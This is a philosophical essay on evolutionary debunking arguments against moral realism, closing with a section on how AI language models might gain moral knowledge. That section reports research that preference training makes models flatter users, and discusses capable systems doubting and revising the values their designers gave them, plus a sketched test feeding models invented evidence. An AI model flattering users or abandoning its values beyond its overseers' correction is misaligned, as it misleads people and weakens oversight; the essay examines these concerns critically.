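McKay's main argument is against FitzPatrick, but it applies to any rationalist who relies on reflection. It has six steps:

1. To reflect on whether an act is wrong, a person must already have some idea of what makes acts wrong.
2. If she got that idea by reflecting, she must have started from an earlier idea, and this cannot go on forever.
3. So moral reflection ultimately depends on an unreflective grasp of moral properties, which consists of dispositions to form concepts such as "good" and "guilty" and to apply them to particular acts and people.
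4. Selection shaped these dispositions, and it did so without regard to moral truth.
5. If the starting points of a line of reasoning are probably misleading, so are its conclusions.
6. So reflection alone cannot give people knowledge of objective moral truths.

McKay compares the rationalist to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. One assistant tells him that careful reflection will lead him to the right conclusions, but it won't unless he has a better source of information. FitzPatrick suggests that people can train their emotions to respond to moral facts, but McKay asks how they could know which training is right without relying on the moral sense they are trying to improve.

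Careful thought can correct some errors in bad data but not others. Suppose the temperature in a room is 20 degrees and four thermometers read 18, 19, 21 and 22. Their average is right because their errors cancel out. But if the factory had also set all four 5 degrees too high, they would read 23, 24, 26 and 27. Their average would be 25, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, making moral beliefs more consistent can remove scattered errors like those of the first four readings, but it would not reveal a bias that the whole species had inherited.

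McKay thinks culture could not have supplied a better starting point, because ideas undergo selection much as genes do. The belief that contraception is wrong may spread because those who hold it have more children, and a belief in conquest may spread because conquerors impose it on others. He then presents realists with a dilemma. If genetic or cultural selection shaped our moral intuitions, they probably do not track the truth. If neither did, they probably still do not track it, since selection is what normally makes reliable faculties more common than unreliable ones. As a theist, McKay thinks God could have ensured that our intuitions are reliable, but he sees little hope for realism without God.

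### Whether moral reasoning needs moral premises

A rationalist could escape McKay's argument if she could reason to a moral conclusion without starting from any moral idea. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" makes this look impossible, but Shafer-Landau describes an apparent exception found by Arthur Prior. The claim that grass is blue entails that either grass is blue or smoking is immoral. If this "either–or" claim counts as moral, then a moral claim follows from a non-moral one. If it does not, we can combine it with another non-moral claim, that grass is *not* blue, and deduce the moral claim that smoking is immoral.

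Prior's trick cannot help anyone learn whether smoking is immoral. Since grass is not blue, the "either–or" claim is true only if smoking is immoral, so nobody could know the claim was true without already knowing that smoking is immoral. Useful moral reasoning seems to need moral premises, and rationalists generally say that we know the most basic ones by intuition.

These intuitions don't have to be inborn beliefs, though a defender of inborn knowledge may suspect that they are. Nobody is born knowing what a promise is, but someone who has learned what promises are may see at once that there is something wrong with breaking one. According to rationalists, understanding the claim is what supports the belief. In the same way, people have to learn the names of the colours, but most accept as soon as they think about it that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time.

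But a claim can also seem true because of an inherited inclination. Koon's aliens mistook an inherited aversion to certain regions for a duty to stay out of them. If our moral intuitions are like theirs, the rationalist's premises do come from our inborn nature, and calling them intuitions does not make them more trustworthy.

The rationalist can best answer McKay by distinguishing what a person needs to *understand* a moral claim from her *evidence* for it. Children may have to count pebbles before they can understand addition, but pebbles don't prove theorems about prime numbers. Similarly, a person might need to have felt sympathy or anger to understand the word "wrong", but it doesn't follow that these feelings are her evidence that torture is wrong. FitzPatrick gives a comparable example. Our distant ancestors may have believed in gods for reasons unrelated to whether gods exist. A person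 who believes in God today because the laws of physics seem finely tuned for life need not give up her belief when she learns this.

The believer in this example has evidence from physics, which does not depend on the ancient belief in gods, but the moral rationalist has only her understanding of the claim. She can often say more than Koon's aliens, who could point to nothing about the regions that would explain why they were forbidden. She can say, for example, that torture causes terrible pain to someone who wants it to stop. But if a critic asks why the pain counts against the act, she can probably say only that it obviously does.

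McKay's argument also has a gap, in its fourth step. FitzPatrick complains that critics like McKay assume that our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay replies that he assumes only that the *starting points* of reflection are probably misleading, and argues from there to the beliefs we reach by reflecting. His argument is therefore not circular, but he still needs a reason to think the starting points are misleading, and his reason is the debunking argument. If Vavova is right that the debunking argument cannot show this without moral assumptions, McKay has shown that reflection could not lead us from bad starting points to moral knowledge, but not that our starting points are bad.

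McKay's conclusion does not help the defender of inborn moral knowledge. She agrees with him that moral reasoning depends on something we have by nature, but if he is right, we cannot trust that part.

### The comparison with arithmetic

Even if evolution makes moral reasoning untrustworthy, McKay thinks we can still trust mathematics, because primates who were bad at it would have died younger and had fewer offspring. Selection therefore favoured true beliefs about simple arithmetic, and mathematicians can build on them. But it favoured the belief that we should care for our children whether or not that belief was true.

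The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, among others, has asked whether morality and arithmetic are really so different. He states the evolutionary challenge to morality as the claim that we would have had the same moral beliefs even if the basic moral truths had been very different. The matching question about arithmetic is whether our ancestors would have believed that 1 + 1 = 2 even if it had been false.

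Suppose one of our ancestors watched a lion walk into an empty cave, followed by another. To stay safe, she needed to believe that the cave held two lions. We can explain why this belief was useful by mentioning one lion, another lion and the cave, without treating the *number* two as a further thing that exists independently of us. The lions would have been just as dangerous if numbers did not exist or behaved differently. Selection therefore clearly favoured the ability to keep track of lions, but it is less clear that it favoured true beliefs about numbers as such.

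The comparison between arithmetic and morality is imperfect, however. Even if numbers themselves had no effect on natural selection, our ancestors' beliefs about sums had to match facts about lions, fruit and children. It is hard to find similar facts that moral beliefs had to match. Kindness to a helpful neighbour benefited our ancestors because of what the neighbour did in return, and it would have done so whether or not anyone had a duty to be kind.

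A further difference depends on what mathematics is about. Euclid held that exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any point not on that line. On a globe, where the straightest possible lines are circles like the equator, there are no parallels. Each claim is true of a different kind of surface, so geometers do not ask which is really true. Pluralists about mathematics think the whole subject is like this. They hold that there are very many mathematical structures and that every consistent theory correctly describes some of them.

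If pluralists are right, we can easily explain how mathematicians reach true beliefs. They need only avoid contradicting themselves, since any consistent set of axioms they chose would be true of something. If our ancestors had evolved to favour different axioms, they would have discovered different truths and made no mistake.

Moral realists cannot say the same about morality. The raiders have one consistent moral code and the villagers another. A pluralist about morality could say that taking the villagers' grain is right in the raiders' sense and wrong in the villagers' sense. But a young raider who knows both still has to decide whether to take the grain. Moral realists think there is one correct answer to his question, and that a consistent code can give the wrong one.

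The comparison with mathematics therefore helps the rationalist only if pluralism is false. Mathematicians would then know facts about one special set of objects that cannot affect them, so such knowledge must be possible, even if nobody can explain it. If pluralism is true, mathematicians never needed insight into a special set of objects, and the rationalist loses her best example of such insight.

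### Which realists need to worry

Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, thinks the threat evolution poses to moral knowledge depends on how people make moral judgements. On the view he calls Representationalism, every moral judgement relies on an intermediate mental state, such as disgust or a gut reaction. On the view he calls Rationalism, people sometimes see directly that a moral claim is true, without an intermediate state that could mislead them. Evolution may have distorted our gut reactions, but a person who sees the truth directly isn't relying on them.

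Bogardus thinks most debunking arguments fail even against Representationalists, because they set the wrong standard for knowledge. Some require sensitivity, which means that a person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. But a jury that has fingerprints, witnesses and DNA evidence can know that nobody framed the defendant, even though it would still believe this if someone had framed him perfectly. Others require safety, which means that the person couldn't easily have been wrong. Bogardus imagines a woman who reads the correct time, 8:22, from a very accurate clock. Unknown to her, a nearby radioactive substance could have frozen the clock at 8:22 at any moment, but it hasn't. He thinks it obvious that she knows the time even though she could easily have been wrong, but some readers may feel that she was just lucky.

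Bogardus finds one argument more threatening. Suppose your thermometer reads 70 degrees and another in the same room reads 80. If you have no independent reason to prefer either, it would be arbitrary to trust yours just because it is yours. Now suppose our species could easily have evolved to have different gut reactions. We would judge those creatures wrong based on our reactions, but they would have judged us wrong based on theirs. A Representationalist has no other way to check, so Bogardus thinks it would be arbitrary for her to claim moral knowledge. Hanson, by contrast, thought that creatures who evolved so differently were too remote from us to matter.

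A Rationalist can say that she is better placed than those creatures, just as someone who can add is better placed than a friend who insists on an absurd sum. A person who believes that God has told us what is right can say the same. Bogardus concludes that the argument should worry only naturalists, meaning people who treat the methods of science as the only basic source of evidence. Naturalists in this sense need not think that moral facts are natural facts. They can give up moral realism or accept Rationalism, but Bogardus thinks a power of direct insight would be very surprising if naturalism were true.

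Bogardus's conclusion is too reassuring. Rationalism protects people from the argument only if they really have the insight it describes, and believing in Rationalism doesn't give them that insight. The raider may feel that he just sees that killing a stranger who resists is brave, but that feeling may come only from his upbringing. Bogardus himself says that if moral judgements depend on gut reactions, reflection is hopeless, like a brain in a vat trying to work out by pure thought that its experiences are fake. The Rationalist needs a way to tell direct insight from a gut reaction that feels like insight.

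### Contact with facts that do nothing

Rationalists who think that moral facts have no effects need to explain how anyone's reasoning could respond to them. FitzPatrick avoids the problem by holding that moral facts help explain our beliefs. Shafer-Landau, although a non-naturalist, also thinks it worth considering whether moral facts have effects. Economic facts have effects even though they depend entirely on what individual people do, and he sees no reason why moral facts couldn't have them too. But we can trace the effects of a recession on wages and prices, while the only thing non-natural moral facts might be needed to explain is our belief in them.

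Shafer-Landau replies that moral facts would not be unusual if they caused nothing. We know that 113 + 223 = 336, and we know truths about what is possible or necessary, although such facts do not seem to cause anything. An argument that made moral knowledge a miraculous coincidence would make all a priori knowledge one too, and few people are willing to give up a priori knowledge. This is a good reason not to conclude that moral knowledge is impossible, but it doesn't explain how moral knowledge works.

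Shafer-Landau admits that people who have begun to doubt their moral sense can't restore their confidence by appealing to moral beliefs. He compares them to someone dizzy from spinning who tries to point west. Her feeling that west is to her left doesn't help, but a landmark would. He suggests that we might find such a landmark by showing that we know basic moral truths through the same ability that gives us other a priori knowledge. We have good reason to trust that ability elsewhere, so we would have some reason to trust it in morality. He leaves open whether anyone can show this.

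An ability such as reasoning can be reliable about one subject and unreliable about another. People who disagree about a sum can usually settle it by redoing it, and engineers who rely on arithmetic build bridges that stay up. But Sidgwick, who reasoned about ethics as carefully as anyone, couldn't decide whether he ought to put his own good or everyone's first.

The rationalist therefore has to explain why understanding a moral claim would lead someone to believe it only if it is true. This is easy when a claim is true by definition, since anyone who understands the word "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried. But the claim that a stranger's suffering is a reason to help him does not seem to be true by definition. Two people could know equally well what suffering is like, reason equally carefully, and still disagree about whether a stranger's suffering matters. The rationalist has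 to say what one of them understood that the other missed, and how a fact that affects neither of them could have made the difference.

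## Whether inborn beliefs could match the moral truth without tracking it

Rationalists have trouble explaining how facts that affect nothing could influence anyone's reasoning. Some realists think nobody needs to explain this, because a belief can match a fact without being influenced by it. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a woman sees a fire in a fireplace and infers that smoke is coming out of the chimney. The smoke has no effect on her, but she isn't right by luck, because the fire explains both the smoke and her belief.

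According to a third-factor reply to the debunker, something similar connects moral beliefs with moral truths. This reply would be especially useful to someone who thinks moral knowledge is inborn, since she has already ruled out experience and reasoning as ways of reaching the truth.

### Survival, rights and pleasure

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the hardest task for realists is to explain why our beliefs about what we ought to do correlate with truths that do not depend on us. When two sets of facts correlate, it is usually because one causes the other or consists in it. Neither explanation is open to a realist like Enoch (see the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010), so he looks for something that explains both the beliefs and the truths. He calls his solution a pre-established harmony, a phrase from Leibniz, who thought God had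 made minds and bodies correspond without either affecting the other.

Enoch's moral premise is that survival is at least somewhat good. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Dustin Locke (2020) reject this kind of reply, but first they illustrate it with the belief that it is good to feed one's children. People have this belief because parents who had it fed their children, and more of those children survived. The belief is true because feeding children keeps them alive and survival is good. So the fact that food keeps children alive helps to explain both the belief and its truth. Food could not easily have failed to do this, and parents could not easily have lacked the belief, so the belief is safe, meaning that they could not easily have been wrong.

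However, an act can be somewhat good and still be wrong. The raiders' children survive the winter on stolen grain, so Enoch's premise implies that the raid is good in some way, but not that it is right. Crummett and Swenson similarly object in *God and moral knowledge* that most of what our ancestors had to do to survive could easily have been bad overall, as killing one's brothers presumably would be even for creatures that lived like bees.

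Erik Wielenberg, a realist who does not believe in God, starts from rights instead. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, his third factor is a set of mental faculties, such as reason, that evolved because they were useful and that enable people to believe they have rights. His moral premise, which Richard Carrier quotes in a critical blog post, is that any being that can reason, suffer, set itself goals and choose between right and wrong necessarily has certain rights, including rights to life and liberty. The faculties therefore explain both why people believe they have rights and why that belief is true.

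If Wielenberg's premise is correct, hardly anyone who believes she has rights could be mistaken, since she needs most of those faculties to have the belief. But this applies only to beliefs about one's own rights. The raider has the same faculties, and he could resent being robbed as a violation of his rights while denying that strangers have any.

Wielenberg's *Robust Ethics* (2014) gives a more general account, which Craig summarises in *Moral Knowledge and God's Existence* (2018). An unconscious process classifies something as having certain non-moral features, and this triggers a moral belief about it. The same features cause the thing to have the moral property. For example, a person might register that an act causes pain for fun and find herself believing that it is wrong, and the fact that it causes pain for fun is what makes it wrong. This works only if the right features trigger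 the right beliefs. In the raider's case, the process may classify the guard as a stranger and trigger the belief that the raider may kill him.

Moral Apologetics' *Making Sense of Morality* raises the different problem that people have these mental abilities to different degrees, and some lack them, yet everyone is supposed to have equal rights. Wielenberg could say that anyone above a certain minimum has full rights, but newborn babies would not reach it.

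In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Knut Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. Skarsaune explains that selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food and their children's welfare. People tend to value what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good, the things selection led them to value in this way are usually good too, because they are pleasant.

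The possibility that we could have evolved differently poses little difficulty for this reply. If our ancestors had evolved to enjoy rotten meat, they would have believed that eating it was good for them, and they would have been right. On Skarsaune's view, selection produced both the value of certain things and the belief in that value by making those things pleasant, though it did not make pleasure itself good.

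Street had anticipated an answer like this and objected that the badness of pain is not independent of our attitudes, because a sensation that nobody minded would not be a pain. Skarsaune replies that realists never meant to deny this, since their claim is that moral facts do not depend on what people *judge*. Whether a man is in pain depends on how he feels, but it could still be an objective truth that pain is bad for whoever feels it.

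Skarsaune does not insist that his premise is true. He argues that if it is false, many or most of our beliefs about value are false, whatever we say about evolution. For example, we would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic. So a realist can admit without embarrassment that, if she is wrong about pleasure and pain, selection has badly distorted her beliefs about value. This is a clever way to avoid Street's dilemma, but someone who wants to claim moral knowledge still has to say that the premise is true.

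The premise is also about what is good *for* a person. If the raider enjoys the honour he wins, the raid is good for him in one respect, but that doesn't settle whether he may take the villagers' grain. Skarsaune grants that selection may have misled us on other matters, such as by inclining us to treat outsiders worse. He thinks its influence there is weaker, because most people he knows reject such treatment. He does not claim to give a general account of moral knowledge.

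### Whether the replies are circular

Each of these philosophers takes a moral premise from the same moral sense that the debunker questions. Korman and Locke write in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism* that third-factor theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question".

The usual answer is that we can't defend our other ways of forming beliefs without relying on them either. We check our eyesight by looking again or by reading an optician's chart. Our only evidence that the future will resemble the past is that it has done so until now.

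In their paper on feeding children, Korman and Locke agree that the charge of circularity fails. If we could never rely on a disputed claim, a single conversation with a sceptic who doubted everything would leave us with no justified beliefs. If we could never trust a source without independent evidence that it was reliable, we would need a further source for that evidence, and so on forever. Korman and Locke accept that we are entitled to trust our moral sense, as we trust memory, until we have a reason not to.

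A critic might say that people can use their eyesight to discover that it is unreliable, as when a woman with poor eyesight sees herself miss a step, but can't test their moral sense this way. If our ancestors had evolved to value dominance, their philosophers could have argued that dominance is good, that selection made people value it, and that selection had therefore led them to the truth. Because any set of values can pass this kind of test, passing it is little evidence that ours are correct.

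This is a good objection to treating a third-factor reply as *evidence* that our values are correct. It does not show that we must abandon them, because induction has the same defect. A gambler who believes that whatever has failed so far is bound to work next time can defend his method by pointing out that it has always failed, but we still don't give up induction. The important question is therefore whether learning about evolution gives us a reason to stop trusting the moral sense.

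### Whether matching the truth is enough

Korman and Locke think that it does, at least for realists who accept that moral facts play no part in explaining moral beliefs. Someone who uses a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, to find out who has a crush on her should give up the resulting beliefs when she realises that the facts had no influence on the answers. A third-factor theorist will reply that this is only because the toy could easily have been wrong, whereas our moral beliefs could not easily have been wrong.

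They reply with the story of Jack, who believes that protons cause the streaks in cloud chambers because some Martians told him so. The Martians had never done any physics. They just liked the sound of the word "proton", as a deep law of Martian psychology made them do. They could not easily have told him anything else, and it is a law of nature that protons cause such streaks, so Jack could not easily have been wrong. Even so, he should drop the belief when he finds out where it came from. He can't defend it by arguing that it is safe because protons do cause the streaks and the Martians were bound to say so.

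In a second version, Jack learns in an ordinary way that a proton has just passed through a chamber, and he infers that there is a streak in it. The proton now explains both the streak and his belief, just as the fire explains both the smoke and the woman's belief. But Jack still shouldn't believe there is a streak, because he has no good reason to think that protons cause them, whereas the woman has seen smoke coming out of chimneys before. A third factor helps only someone who is already entitled to believe the principle that connects it to the truth. In Enoch's case, the principle is that survival is good.

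A version of the objection published in 2023 is about such basic principles. Its premise is that we should give up a belief unless we can think that we have it because of the fact that makes it true, or because of something that also explains that fact. The belief that feeding children is good might meet this condition, because the same fact about food explains both why we have the belief and why it is true. But the third-factor theorist has conceded that the goodness of survival does not explain why we believe survival is good. She also thinks that moral truths are independent of natural ones, so she can hardly say that some fact about our evolution explains why survival is good. She must therefore suspend judgement about whether it is, and then she can't explain why feeding children is good either.

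The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, who defends the other side, asks how any information could oblige us to give up beliefs without threatening our judgement that they were almost bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that such information does threaten this judgement, by taking away our reasons for it. Once Jack has learned about the Martians, he can't use their claim about protons to show that he was bound to be right.

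Korman and Locke's own rule is still unfinished, however. It is roughly that we should give up a belief if we think it neither explains nor is explained by any facts about its subject. Past sunsets explain our belief that the sun will set in the west, so this belief passes if its subject is sunsets, but not if its subject is the future. They also apply the rule to mathematics, so anyone who is sure of arithmetic but doubts that numbers explain anything about her has a reason to resist it. Bhogal agrees with them that an explanatory connection is needed, and thinks the debunking argument against non-naturalists succeeds if and only if it is.

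Jack's case is persuasive, but it may not settle the matter for morality. Jack had only the Martians' word for his premise, whereas a realist might say she can see for herself that survival is good. But then she is claiming rational insight, and that insight, rather than the third factor, supports her belief.

### Accepting the match as luck

A bolder realist can concede that it would take an enormous stroke of luck for our moral beliefs to be true, and maintain that we had it. As Korman and Locke describe her reasoning, she asks herself whether it is good to feed one's children and finds that it is. She then notices that she believes this, so her belief is true. She checks many other moral beliefs in the same way and concludes that she has been miraculously lucky. Korman and Locke admire the "sheer chutzpah" of this reply but find it less plausible than a third-factor reply.

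Crummett and Swenson consider a more respectable version, modelled on G. E. Moore's answer to sceptics. On this version, it is more obvious that we know slavery is wrong than that our moral beliefs didn't come to match the truth by a happy accident, so we should accept that they did. Crummett and Swenson allow that this may make it rational to keep believing that we have moral knowledge, but they doubt that anyone would accept the same reasoning from Neora, a character in another of Korman and Locke's examples. Neora learns that she lives in a computer simulation, and that its designers made everyone in it believe in an all-powerful deity because the program crashed otherwise. She can't reasonably reply that the deity is obviously real and that she must have been lucky to end up with a true belief.

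The appeal to luck is also a strange way to defend *knowledge*, since warrant is supposed to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. A clock set at random might happen to be right, and if it keeps perfect time, it will stay right. Yet a person who knew how it had been set would have no good reason to trust it. Inborn moral beliefs would be much like this clock if selection had produced true ones by chance and they were then inherited reliably.

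### A God who guided evolution

We could trust the clock if somebody who knew the time had set it. Crummett and Swenson argue that God could similarly have ensured that our moral intuitions are roughly correct, either by intervening in evolution or by setting it up in the right way. God would know the moral truths, and they think it is easy to see why God might want us to know them too. They conclude that theism explains our moral knowledge better than naturalism, which they define roughly as the view that only the natural world exists. This would also complete the 2017 forum argument in a way its Christian author might welcome.

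An explanation can be better than its rival and still be wrong. Suppose accurate moral beliefs are ten times as likely if God guided evolution as if nobody did. Someone who started out thinking it 50% likely that God guided evolution should now think it about 91% likely, but someone who started at 0.1% should go up only to about 1%. Crummett and Swenson admit that naturalism may have advantages that outweigh this one.

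Craig uses a broader argument from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. If unguided evolution shaped our mental faculties for survival rather than truth, anyone who believes in it has reason to distrust *all* their beliefs, including naturalism. But as Vavova pointed out, useful beliefs about tigers are generally true. Even if Plantinga's argument worked, the problem would not be specific to morality. Wielenberg says we need no more luck to have true moral beliefs than to have true beliefs of any other kind.

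Theists have to rely on a moral premise too. The natural reason to expect God to give people moral knowledge is that God is good and it is good for people to have it. The debunker can object to this premise just as she objects to Enoch's. A theist could avoid this objection by finding a reason for God to give us moral knowledge that doesn't depend on any claim about what is good, but that is much harder. Theists do have one advantage over Enoch, because if moral facts influence what God believes, and God influences what we believe, then moral facts help to explain our beliefs, as Korman and Locke require.

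Moral disagreement is hard for this account to explain. If God wanted people to know right from wrong, it is surprising that the Romans left infants outdoors to die and that slave-owning societies lasted so long. Believers disagree too. *Moral Hide-and-Seek*, published by Moral Apologetics, recounts its Christian writer's arguments with fellow believers over whether God has called something a sin, where neither conscience nor scripture gave a clear answer.

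Crummett and Swenson claim only that God ensured "some degree of alignment" between our intuitions and the truth. This allows for a great deal of error, but it also makes the theory less informative. A theist can suggest that God leaves some questions unclear so that people will think for themselves, or that selfishness keeps them from seeing the answers. But the more reasons God might have for leaving people in ignorance, the less reason theism gives us to expect them to have moral knowledge. The pattern of the mistakes also matters, because favouring one's own group over strangers is just the sort of mistake we would expect unguided selection to produce.

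Another question is how God would know moral truths. Baras (2020), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, starts from Hartry Field's challenge to people who believe in mathematical facts that are independent of all minds and cause nothing. They have to explain why mathematicians' beliefs match those facts. Baras argues that, on some versions of theism, using God to explain the match only pushes the problem back a step, because God's beliefs would have to match the facts too. The blogger exapologist (2018), in *Dan Baras' Reliability Challenge for Theistic Platonism*, proposes applying the same reasoning to God's moral knowledge.

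Some theists answer that moral facts depend on God's will, so God knows them by knowing what he wants. Crummett and Swenson worry that this makes morality arbitrary. If keeping promises is right only because God wants us to do it, he can't want us to do it because it is right. The answer also gives up strict moral realism, since it makes moral truth depend on what God wants.

Crummett and Swenson prefer to say that God by nature believes all truths, and could no more be wrong about morality than a man could become a tree. This guarantees that God's moral beliefs are true, but it doesn't explain how moral facts influence them. Yet Crummett and Swenson object to Enoch that even if a belief could not easily have been wrong, that is not enough when nothing connects it with the facts. They could reply that God's beliefs, unlike ours, don't have an origin that gives reason to doubt them. Still,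 if moral facts play no part in explaining what God believes, they play no part in explaining what we believe either, even if God gave us all our moral beliefs.

If God can simply grasp such facts, then it is possible to grasp them, and a rationalist will ask why human reason could not do so to a lesser degree. Korman and Locke's argument does not rule out the rationalist's view, or the naturalist's view that moral facts are among the natural facts that shaped our beliefs. Some people, not all of whom believe in God, believe that the world has its basic features because it is good for it to have them. They too can deny that the match between our beliefs and the moral truth is a coincidence.

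A God who wanted people to know right from wrong could give them the ability to work it out instead of giving them inborn beliefs. John Locke thought God had done this.

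## How a machine could come to know moral truths

A machine has no genes, so it could not inherit moral knowledge as people supposedly do. Any moral truths it knows must have come from its designers, from learning, or from reasoning. Most of the evidence concerns language models, AI systems that developers train to predict text and then usually train further on human judgements or written guidance about how to answer.

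Knowledge requires belief, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. We can still ask where its moral knowledge could come from if we suppose that it has something that works like a belief, meaning a lasting state that affects what it says and does in many different situations.

### What could be innate in a machine

Developers build a language model in stages. They first choose an architecture, which is the layout of an artificial neural network, and a learning rule, which adjusts the strength of the network's connections after each bad prediction. The connections start with random strengths. Developers then train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and they call the result a base model. Finally, they train the base model to give answers people approve of, often by asking people to compare pairs of answers and rewarding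 the kind they prefer.

The model's moral views can be learned even though they are in place before anyone uses it, just as a new employee arrives with moral views she wasn't born with. If innate knowledge is knowledge that experience may prompt but does not supply, then whatever a model picks up from text is learned, because the text supplied it. The later training on guidance is more like an upbringing. Only the architecture and the learning rule resemble a child's inborn capacities, and they contain no claims about right and wrong.

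A designer could also build moral claims into a machine before it learned anything. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) distinguish "blank slate" systems from systems that start out with information about a particular subject. Only the second kind could have innate moral beliefs.

A blank slate may still favour some conclusions over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026) notes that engineers designed the usual language-model architecture to find connections between words that are far apart in a sentence. This may give it something like the bias that Chomsky's followers attribute to children. The entry describes Warstadt and Bowman's test, under which a system is biased if it tends to adopt the same hypothesis in many different environments.

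The same test would work for morality. Researchers could train one copy of a network on the writings of villagers and another on the writings of the raiders who rob them. If both copies condemned the raids, the architecture would probably be part of the reason. If each copy adopted the moral code in its training text, its morality would have come from the text. Even a built-in tendency to condemn raids would not be knowledge unless something connected that tendency with the truth.

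### Beliefs that a designer puts in

An engineer might program a machine to treat torturing people for fun as wrong because she knows that it is wrong. Joyce's pill also implanted a belief, but it did so without regard to whether the belief was true. Unlike natural selection, a designer can choose a belief because it is true. People can trust pocket calculators, for example, because their makers built in the rules of arithmetic for being correct.

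Whether the machine would then *know* that torture is wrong depends partly on what knowledge requires. A reliabilist could say the machine knows this if the engineer installs only moral claims that she knows. Someone who thinks knowledge requires reasons will say the machine needs grounds of its own. Either way, the engineer must have got her knowledge from somewhere, so the question about the first teacher now applies to her.

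Engineers have motives besides truth. A company may want its product to offend nobody, or to stay within the law. A belief installed for such a reason is much more like one caused by the pill, even if it happens to be true, and a machine that discovered its origin would have a reason to doubt the belief.

Dale and Saad think that capable systems may well reason in this way. A system that considers where its values came from will know that humans selected them, and that humans evolved and often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth. They compare this with a religious or political upbringing that backfires when the child decides that her parents knew no better than she does, or that they pressured her unfairly. The machine's discovery would not show that its values were wrong, so it would still have to find out whether the people who chose them knew what they were doing.

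### Taking people's word for it

Language models get most of their moral views from human writing, so testimony is the most obvious source of any moral knowledge they have. McGrath describes a child who gains moral knowledge by trusting reliable people, and a model's position differs from the child's in two ways.

A language model learns to predict what people write, which includes novels, jokes and propaganda as well as sincere advice. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare moral questions with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller.

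Secondly, a model's training text contains contradictory moral views. A child hears mainly from a few adults who mostly agree, but a model may be trained on both a slaveholder's defence of slavery and an abolitionist's reply. This could be an advantage if the model had a good way to choose between them. In practice the choice depends largely on later training, which rewards answers that people like. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) cites research suggesting that such training often makes models flatter their users and tell them they have done nothing wrong. Someone who has treated a friend badly may prefer to hear this, even though it could easily be false.

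An AI system that learned human values perfectly might still learn mistakes. Many proposed solutions to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values, aim to align them with human preferences. Dale and Saad argue that if natural selection shaped some of those preferences independently of moral truth, a system that learns them faithfully will inherit the errors, even though it did not evolve itself. In one of their examples, people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were available to our ancestors. Developers who combine everyone's preferences to decide how AI should behave might then leave out the preferences of digital minds, for reasons unrelated to what those minds deserve.

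Dale and Saad call the standing of evolutionary debunking arguments "extremely controversial" and do not claim that the arguments succeed. But even an unsound argument could change a machine's values if the machine accepted it.

They also doubt that developers could easily train a machine to correct the errors it inherits. The machine could imitate people who respond correctly to debunking arguments, but philosophers disagree about which response is correct. It could learn from people's ratings of its answers, but most people have never studied the question. It might also overgeneralise from a good example. If it learned to distrust favouritism towards our own species because that favouritism comes from tribal feeling, it might also discard the belief that friends and family matter, which has a similar origin but may well be justified.

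Dale and Saad think it is better for a powerful system to change its values too little than too much, provided that its overseers can still correct it. The overseers can fix an inherited error later, but a system that wrongly abandoned a belief such as "killing is bad" might do irreversible damage.

### A parliament of machines

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, and letting it act only when most or all of its members agree. A debunking argument that persuades one member will probably not persuade another, so the parliament will tend to do nothing when it is unsure.

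In one example, developers would train three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. One would respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm) and one as a defender of common-sense morality. All three would be given invented evidence that people's belief that early death is bad has evolutionary causes unconnected with moral truth. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The person would not exist, but the copies would not be told that. If killing required a unanimous vote, one vote against would prevent it.

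Dale and Saad only sketch this test and do not report running it. They warn that the members might collude or fall into groupthink, and that doing nothing on a motorway can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing. Three copies of one model would share any errors learned from the same text, so the members would need to differ in more than their instructions. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the architecture and training data.

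The parliament is meant to prevent disasters, and it would not give machines a new source of moral knowledge. Dale and Saad can tell whether the parliament has passed their test only because they already know that it shouldn't kill someone for a bigger budget.

### Learning from experience

A machine could also learn from cameras, microphones and records of people's lives. If Boyd is right that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, a machine might become very good at studying it, because it could compare the health, friendships and schooling of millions of people, which no human observer could do. Lu discusses programming machines to track measures such as health and happiness scores and to infer moral facts from them. However, someone would first have to tell the machine that these are measures of goodness, and Lu notes that they might not capture all that moral goodness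 means.

If moral facts are non-natural and cause nothing, a camera can't detect them any more than an eye can. A machine may also lack the evidence that people get from feeling. Leibniz thought that we know what joy and sorrow are only by feeling them. If a machine feels nothing, it may have to rely on people to tell it that pain is bad, as someone blind from birth relies on others to tell her what colour things are.

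### Moral judgements without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested how much moral judgement a language model acquires from text alone. They used four base models, which had received no later training on how to answer and had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgements by members of the public. One claim was that it is polite to quit a job without notice.

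When the researchers asked the base models whether such claims were true, the smaller of two Llama models did barely better than chance, and the larger was right about 75% of the time. They then used a procedure that starts by labelling a few claims true or false at random, then proposes labels for other claims and revises earlier ones. It usually keeps a change if the labels then contradict one another less and the model can more easily predict each label from the rest. Nobody tells the model which labels are correct. With this method, all four models matched the public's judgement on at least 81% of the claims and did better than versions of the same models that developers had trained as chatbots.

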